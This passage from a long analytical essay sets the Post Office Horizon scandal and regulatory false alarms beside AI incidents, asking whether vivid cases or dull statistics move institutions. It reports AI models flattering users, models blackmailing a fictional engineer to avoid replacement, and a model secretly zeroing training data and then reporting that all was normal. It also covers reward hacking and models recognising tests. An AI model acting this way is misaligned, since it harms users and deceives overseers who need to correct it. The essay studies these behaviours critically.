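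Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Some people went to prison, and many others lost their businesses or homes repaying money they had never taken. Many remember the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had reported such problems. Each shortfall therefore looked like one person's dishonesty or carelessness, although the pattern across branches would have pointed to the software.

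The information became public gradually:

- In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, including Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales in 2003.
- In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, reported that two faults had affected 76 branches.
- In 2015 the BBC program *Panorama* investigated the prosecutions.
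- In December 2019, in a case that Bates and 554 others had brought, a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

The early reports named real people and described their ruin but changed little, which is evidence that a moving story isn't enough. The Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of this advice until 2020. As with asbestos, an organization with a lot to lose held the evidence that would have proved its critics right.

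ITV, a British television channel, broadcast the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on the first four days of January 2024. On January 9 the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, said she would return a state honor after more than a million people signed a petition. The next day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a law to clear convicted subpostmasters as a group. Parliament passed it in May, and it quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed a similar law soon after.

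The Post Office case comes close to a test of the same facts in a dull and a vivid form. The main facts had been in a public judgment for four years, and the drama didn't change who was responsible or what compensation would cost. Between December 2020 and January 2024, the courts overturned 93 convictions, about 30 a year. At that rate, the remaining 800 or so would have taken 27 years. Progress was slow partly because many people were too distrustful or exhausted to appeal.

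But a lot was already under way. A public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses had been running since 2021. The government had set up several compensation schemes, and in September 2023 it offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction a court had overturned. A bill to give the government more time to pay compensation was before Parliament. Most importantly, on December 14, 2023, an official advisory board on compensation recommended overturning all the convictions, so ministers had the proposal before the drama began, though they hadn't accepted it.

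They also had a respectable reason to hesitate. Clearing people by law meant Parliament overruling the courts, and it would inevitably clear some who had stolen money. The government accepted this so that more innocent people would be cleared, and it required people to sign a statement that they were innocent before they could receive compensation. The drama seems to have made that choice politically acceptable, and perhaps made further delay hard to defend. An approaching general election gave all parties another reason to hurry.

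Besides adding emotion, the drama told millions of people about a scandal that many of them had barely heard of, and within days a law firm reported that about 50 more possible victims had contacted it. A dry documentary with an equally large audience might have had some of the same effect. Experiments on the identified-victim effect have found that one person's story adds little or nothing to donations on average, which is another reason to think the size of the audience mattered.

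The drama probably turned a proposal into a law within months, when it might otherwise have taken years or failed, but it did little to help officials discover the problem. *Alice, a Fight for Life* had a similar effect on a committee's recommendations, which had been waiting for three years when it was broadcast. But these two programs are famous because governments responded, and many moving programs lead to nothing. If the pattern holds for AI, a vivid incident would be most useful to people who had already worked out what to do about a slow failure.

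Neither program clearly made the government overreact. In both cases the vivid story corrected earlier neglect, which is better evidence that institutions neglect slow failures than that they overreact to vivid ones.

### Counting false alarms

Asbestos and Horizon are cases of missed warnings, so a fair test also needs cases where the danger turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four. To qualify, a case needed both action by a regulator, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence that justified at least 67% confidence that the danger was absent.

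The cases they rejected show how much this definition leaves out:

| | Example | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain | It harmed some sensitive high-altitude forests |
| Undecided | Mobile phones and brain cancer | Too little evidence on long-term use |
| No regulation | Measles vaccine and autism | Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Nuclear power | Waste and cost were also reasons to stop building |
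| One risk traded for another | Nitrites in cured meat | They can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |

The definition considers only whether a risk exists, not how large it is. Suppose a regulation costs $10 billion and prevents one death. Most people would call that excessive, but it could never count as a false alarm in this review because the risk was real. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was one of the critics who dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests. The damage to some forests proves him wrong under this definition, but it doesn't settle whether preventing the damage was worth the cost.

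Proof that a risk is absent is also rare. At the time of the review, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. About a third of the 88 cases therefore stayed undecided, and some may later prove to be false alarms. In 2024, a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

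Without the undecided cases, the unregulated ones and the trade-offs, about 29 real risks and four false alarms remain. This raises the share of false alarms from 5% of all 88 cases to roughly 12% of these 33. That is still low, especially since most of the 88 came from a few works by critics who were looking for examples of overreaction. Embarrassingly for those critics, about a third of their examples were real dangers.

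In 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that Hansen and his colleagues had counted some uncertain dangers as real, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts or by accepting a disputed statistical association as causal. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their judgments are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they think the number of false alarms would remain small. It is hard to know how much the total depends on who sorted the cases without a second team sorting them independently.

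Wildavsky and Sunstein had also made a more general objection to precaution before the review appeared. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely by trying new things and correcting their mistakes. Rules can prevent the visible harm done by dangerous products, but they also cause harm when they block useful ones, and the people whom those products would have saved never find out. Counting only regulations known to be mistaken misses most of this harm, because a blocked product may never get far enough for anyone to prove it safe.

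Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* that precaution can't guide a decision when every option carries risks. Banning nuclear power avoids one danger but may increase air pollution from coal. He thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, often the ones that come most easily to mind, and overlook the rest. This complaint is very close to the claim that vivid AI failures get too much attention and dull ones too little.

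The four accepted cases offer some support for this. In 1976 a virus related to the 1918 influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. American officials remembered that the 1918 influenza had killed 40 to 50 million people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because blight had ruined part of the previous year's harvest. Regulators delayed food irradiation, whose name alone may cause alarm. Warning labels on saccharin began with a study of rats. But Hansen and Tickner found few similarities between the four cases and attributed each mainly to reasonable scientific concern, and none of the cases is a test of the effect of emotion.

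A false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision either. The swine flu program was expected to cost $135 million, while the influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the program would have been worth its price with even a 7% chance of a similar pandemic:

135 ÷ (0.5 × 3,900) ≈ 0.07

Several theories about influenza suggested a higher chance. But the calculation leaves out side effects, and the vaccinations caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials feared that distributing it would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

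The European Environment Agency argues that more false alarms are worth accepting when the possible harm is irreversible, such as the extinction of a species, because a government can cancel its precautions if research later shows that the danger was not real. This is convincing when the precaution is temporary. An AI developer that delays a model for a month to investigate a worrying trend can still release it afterward. But a precaution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a country stops building reactors and burns coal for 20 years instead, and people die from the smoke.

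## Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was behaving slightly oddly, and OpenAI had to decide whether to delay its release. A delay would have been easy to reverse, but OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become much more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

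### How the update happened

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the episode. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

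The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan and the model can reply honestly or flatteringly. The scores are invented:

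| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 6 |
| User ratings | 5 | 9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training still favors the honest reply after one change gives user approval a weight of 20%, but a second change of the same size makes it favor flattery.

Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behavior, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm that malicious users might cause. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

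Experienced staff also spent time chatting with the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on these impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

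The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said the model had fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

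### A feeling lost to the numbers

The testers' unease was a useful warning, but favorable numbers outweighed it and the launch went ahead. This is good evidence against the simple claim that institutions pay more attention to feelings than to dull evidence.

The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence against a more careful version of the claim. The testers felt only faint unease and had no victim or shocking conversation to point to, so their warning had little emotional salience even though it was a feeling. A transcript of the model encouraging someone's delusion might have had more influence.

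The favorable numbers also partly reflected users' feelings, since a thumbs-up often records a moment's pleasure. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When many users' quick good feelings were turned into a statistic, they looked more objective than the doubts of a few experts. The company's commercial interest in releasing a model that people enjoy may also have mattered.

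Hindsight may make the decision look worse than it was. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any particular one. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, too few to show how reliable such impressions were.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. This gives hunches a formal role, but staff still have to decide how strong a hunch must be to block a launch.

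### The flattery that remained

The extreme version was easy to notice because it reached a huge number of people at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in 100,000 had received an absurd reply, 5,000 people could have posted one online. A trial with 50,000 users would probably have produced one case or none. Users could also compare the model with the one they had used the week before.

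There is no such comparison for milder sycophancy, which persisted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on three sets of messages. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of their actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of actions involving things like deception or illegality.

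The study's headline finding is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the person's action in 39% of cases and the models in roughly 87%.

These rates count only replies with a clear verdict, which the typical model gave to just 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint of the same study that the findings held when they also counted implicit approval.

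Newer models still flatter users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 390 conversations of ten turns each, in which a simulated user put pressure on the model. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favored those in which another model had already failed, so everyday rates are probably much lower. But 94% of the failures they cited came after the model's first reply, which suggests that tests with a single question miss most of the problem.

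The best figures for everyday use come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its Claude models what to do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back. Another Claude model did the grading, so it may have overlooked the kinds of flattery that Claude models tend to produce.

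Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships. In a test using real conversations where earlier versions had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of this came from the new training. The company chose what to fix from a table of rates, without a particular victim to prompt it. But sycophancy was already a well-known problem by then, partly because of GPT-4o, so the rates alone might not have led to the fix.

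### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

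The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI persuading people they had been wrong. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral AI for comparison instead. In one of their tests, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

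The main experiment assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to use no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people.

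These effects are small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody could detect such a difference in their own life, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts. The experiment ran for only three weeks, so it can't show whether the difference lasts.

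Users are also poorly placed to warn anyone about sycophancy. Fortune (2026) reported that participants in the Stanford study by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic and other replies as about equally objective. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. People who enjoy a failure without recognizing it won't report it, and training on their ratings may lead the next model to repeat it.

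Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe risk, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average. They also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though different kinds of people may have been submitting it.

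### Deaths, lawsuits and laws

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Raine died about two weeks before the extremely flattering April update, which OpenAI later withdrew, so the lawsuit concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

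Institutions responded quickly. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations. It introduced parental controls in September. That month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children. Adam's father also testified to a Senate subcommittee.

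In October California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. The bill dated from January, seven months before the Raines' lawsuit, and followed the death of a 14-year-old in Florida whose mother sued the company Character.AI in 2024. New York had passed a similar law in May. Publicity about the Raines' lawsuit probably helped a proposal that already existed, as the television programs about asbestos and the Post Office had.

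More lawsuits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a California court combined several such cases into one proceeding. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

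### OpenAI's population estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of distress or dependence. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

| | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
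| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures also count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and any product with so many users will have some who are suicidal.

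Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users have suicidal plans, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people correctly and about 700 wrongly, giving an estimate of 0.15% when the true rate is 0.10%. OpenAI warned about this problem and said its estimates might change substantially.

The company published these numbers with an estimate that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies in sensitive conversations. But it didn't give the rate of undesired replies in ordinary use before or after the change, so readers can't work out how many people still received one. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies undesired if the earlier rate was 10%, but only 0.35% if it was 1%.

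In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It had known for some time that reliance might be a problem. The New York Times reported that a study by OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Yet in May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for releasing models.

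This sequence fits the claim, since a statistical finding went unaddressed for months while a death and a lawsuit led to new controls within weeks. But the finding was weak evidence of harm. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the month-long trial found no significant effect of the conditions researchers assigned. Heavier use was associated with greater loneliness and dependence, but lonely people may use chatbots more. OpenAI had a reason to study the question further before changing its tests, though a test of emotional reliance would have been a fairly easy precaution.

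The legal system would favor individual cases even if judges and legislators had no emotional reaction to them, because a family can sue over a death but nobody can easily sue over a 0.19-point drop in satisfaction with friends. Some of the difference in attention is also justified, because a death is far more serious than a flattering reply. The identified-victim effect is itself in doubt.

### Whether the cases widened or narrowed attention

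Stories about individuals did lead some institutions to the wider problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy began as a response to a newspaper article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling". Lawsuits have also broadened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Besides suicide and violence, they cite bad tax advice, harm to critical thinking, and sycophancy that allegedly manipulates users and makes them dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

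The first rules and safety features are narrower. An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed that part and kept the requirements about suicide. Industry opposition could explain that choice as well as emotion could. OpenAI says that one of its later projects, which helps ChatGPT recognize danger that builds up over a conversation, covers only self-harm and harm to others. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a "currently unregulated" category of harm.

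The deaths widened public discussion more than they widened companies' duties. A company could currently meet all of California's requirements on suicide with a chatbot that flatters users who are not suicidal. One good reason for this gap is that a regulator can check whether a chatbot directs a suicidal person to help, but it is much harder to write a rule against flattery without making chatbots worse in other ways. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritize accuracy, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share of conversations in which it failed to respond properly to a user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for warmth avoided this problem and cut sycophancy to 24.9%, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test.

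## The Claude blackmail experiment

In May 2025, weeks after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, Anthropic reported that a new model had tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The engineer, his affair and the threat to expose it were all fictional. Of the vivid AI findings, this one is the most likely to have received more attention than it warranted.

### The test

The finding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's abilities, tests and risks. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

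The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not. The testers had left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

In June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an email agent at a company called Summit Bridge. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace it that day with a system that had a more global outlook, and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans.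 These are some of the blackmail rates, each from 100 runs:

| | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 0% |

Finding a secret was therefore not enough to make any model blackmail someone. Removing the goal conflict roughly halved the average blackmail rate, and GPT-4.1's fell to zero. With both the threat and the conflict in place, instructing Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%.

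The researchers also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It called the situation real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. Even if it had blackmailed in all the remaining runs, where it took no position, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% when it wasn't asked to decide. Anthropic suggests that models may normally assume a scenario is real, though it warns that their written reasoning may not reflect what drives their behavior.

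### What the 96% measures

The researchers reached these rates by searching for them. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also blocked other solutions, for example by implying that Johnson's colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that Alex couldn't reach the rest of the board. The rate of blackmail in real use would be:

blackmail per session = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail when it does

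The experiment measured only how often models resorted to blackmail in the test situation, not how often such a situation arises. If it arises once in ten million sessions, a 96% blackmail rate would mean one case in about 10 million sessions, and a 37% rate would mean one in about 27 million. That difference matters less than the uncertainty about how often the situation arises, since the once-in-ten-million figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the study.

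### The rest of the system card

The same document contained several less dramatic findings, which makes it possible to compare them with the blackmail test. The last column below counts the pages in the section on each finding:

| | What Anthropic reported | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 84% of runs in a staged test | Less than 1 |
| Incomplete reasoning | The model's written reasoning often omitted information that affected its behavior | About 2 |
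| Obeying harmful instructions | Early versions readily planned terrorist attacks when prompted | About 3 |
| Reward hacking | 51% of coding tasks that had no honest solution | About 12 |

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. In this test, a model might write a program that returned the expected answers without doing the calculation. Anthropic wrote far more about reward hacking than about blackmail. It described the extreme acts of self-preservation as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, and concluded that its concerns about Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk.

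Nobody seems to have systematically counted how reporters or officials used the system card, but four news stories can serve as an illustration. Blackmail was in the headlines of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025). Fortune (2025) opened with it, and Quartz described the test in detail. Fortune and Quartz also mentioned the model's obedience to harmful instructions, and Axios explained that the model's new safety rating was largely about weapons. Searching for blackmail turns up stories about blackmail, so these four can't show what share of the coverage was about it. But Anthropic wrote in June that this "one detail" had attracted widespread attention.

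Ordinary news judgment could explain much of the imbalance. Reward hacking had fallen by an average of 67% since Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic was reporting progress on a known problem. Anthropic had also largely fixed the obedience problem before release, but blackmail was more common than in earlier models. One could still argue that blackmail got too much attention, because it required an elaborate plot, while the reward hacking occurred in tasks designed to resemble real users' requests.

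A later correction shows how easily people can overlook a dull number. Anthropic first reported that a simple prompt reduced Opus 4's reward hacking on the impossible tasks to 5%, then corrected the figure to 19%. In the corrected card, Anthropic still describes the improvement as more than ninefold, although a drop from 51% to 19% is less than threefold.

Perhaps the most serious warning in the card came from Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it even internally. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to the model's excessive obedience, which it reduced partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Anthropic believed the final model behaved much better, but it had no results for that model on Apollo's tests.

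### The objection to staged scenes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the blackmail study, among others. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviews research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs.

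Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. Their best example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

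They argue that the blackmail study shows a model can produce harmful behavior, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. They also think much of the alarm comes from the plot. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. If researchers described a similar conflict as an AI resisting shutdown, readers would find it far more frightening.

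This comparison is close to the ideal test of emotional salience, but developers train models to refuse seriously harmful acts, and a choice of dessert can't show whether that training works. In several runs, the models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed anyway. The menacing content makes the experiment memorable, but it is also part of what the experiment measures.

The complaint about controls also applies less to *Agentic Misalignment* than to some other studies, since it tested versions without the threat or the conflict and found no blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment* acknowledges other weaknesses, including that putting the affair and the replacement so close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model used a detail because a story wouldn't normally include it for no reason. In defense of the design, it argues that the aim was to find possible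 failures before they caused harm, and that prompts tuned on Claude models worked on most of the others too. It also notes that Opus 4 misbehaved more when it said the scene was real, so the test might understate the danger.

That last argument has two weaknesses. The model sorted the runs itself, so the runs it classified as real may have differed from the rest in other ways. A scenario can also be very unlikely even if the model classifies it as real.

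Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the danger seriously and because lurid press coverage can influence policy. A researcher from their institute later worked with Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) on a follow-up to the blackmail study. The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, defends case studies as "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats, because developers who have seen one example can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

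### A scene for policymakers

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team has described the vividness as deliberate, telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers. The employee wanted "results that are visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This single remark shows that someone close to the work held much the same view as the claim, that people overlook misalignment until they feel something about it. It doesn't show whether policymakers actually responded that way, or that the team set out to find a striking scene. They may have found one while testing and then recognized its value.

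A vivid demonstration can inform people honestly if they also hear about its limits. Fortune told its readers that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and that the model had only two real options.

The 2026 follow-up used plainer scenarios. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project at an AI company and objected to a planned training run. After the project's leader overruled it, the model replaced the data needed for the run with zeros, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the leader asked specific questions. The model secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation. Of the other 11 models, ten never did so and one did once. Lynch and colleagues warn that such rates can't be used to rank models, because the researchers had adapted the scenario to the models they were studying.

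This failure is arguably more important than blackmail, since AI companies already use models for research and a falsified experiment could mislead the people checking a model's safety. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) focused on another simulation, in which Claude Opus 4.5 overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His name appeared in the transcripts but not in the 14,000-word post. Journalists had good reason to report a detail the post had left out, but the story suggests that researchers can't fully control how vivid their findings become, because reporters can search the transcripts for a more dramatic scene.

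Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack was much milder than blackmail, but it makes the idea of an AI agent coercing someone harder to dismiss as fiction.

### How later models behave

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail.

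That record begins with Haiku 4.5, whose results are weak evidence. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account. The company had also declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 in its system card, which Willison quotes. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it recognized the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

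Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Sonnet 4.5 is the only released model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models. This risk is greater with a famous test, because a company may feel pressure to fix the well-known behavior, and the improved score can then make the whole model look safer than it is.

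Those models also have perfect scores, but they increasingly register the scene as a possible test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating the numbers inside a model into readable text. For runs in which Claude chose not to blackmail, the method produced explanations such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even when Claude had written nothing of the kind. The method sometimes invents details, so a single explanation is weak evidence. But it also found signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of one coding test and 26% of problems in another, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations examined.

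Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' perfect scores. Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs that it called a test. If a newer model always recognized the test but otherwise behaved like Opus 4, it would have about a 0.1% chance of never blackmailing in 100 runs. Training therefore probably improved the models' behavior, unless newer models are more certain that they are in a test. Either way, the test can no longer measure what they would do in a real situation.

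### Distorted priorities or a useful example

If the blackmail scenario distorted priorities, less dramatic problems should have received less attention because of it. There is little sign of this inside Anthropic, which had already built new tests for reward hacking and increased its monitoring during training.

The suspected cause was also dull, a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model talked to a user but took no actions, while in the blackmail test it acted on its own and used software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap led the model to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave as an AI in such a story might. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in a related test when the AI character was called Claude than when it had another name.

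One remedy was to train Claude on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Although these conversations didn't resemble the blackmail scene, training on them reduced misbehavior in that scene and improved the model's results on a broader safety assessment. This supports the more favorable reading, that a memorable example helped people understand and fix a general weakness. But testers had found other problems in the Claude 4 models, including obedience to harmful instructions, so Anthropic would probably have revised its training anyway.

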